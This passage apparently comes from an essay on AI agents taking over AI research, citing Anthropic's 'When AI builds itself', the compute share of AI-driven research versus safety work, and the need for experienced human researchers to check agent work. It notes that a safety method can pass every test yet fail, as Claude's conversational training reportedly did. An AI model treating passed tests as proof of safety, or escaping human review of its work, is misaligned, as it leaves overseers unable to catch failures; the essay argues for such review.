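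AI systems may shorten these lead times. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. A manager could in principle switch thousands of agents from capabilities to safety in an afternoon, without hiring or retraining anyone. So far, there is no sign that companies are using most of this labour for safety. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research used about twice as much compute as all safety work, though the two categories may overlap.

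Agents would also need people to check their work. Researchers can tell how well a faster training method works by running it, but a safety method can pass every available test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to include, as Claude's conversational training did. Experienced researchers who can recognise such failures may become the scarce resource, and a company can't create them by reallocating chips. That is a good reason to train more of them before fast deployment is certain.
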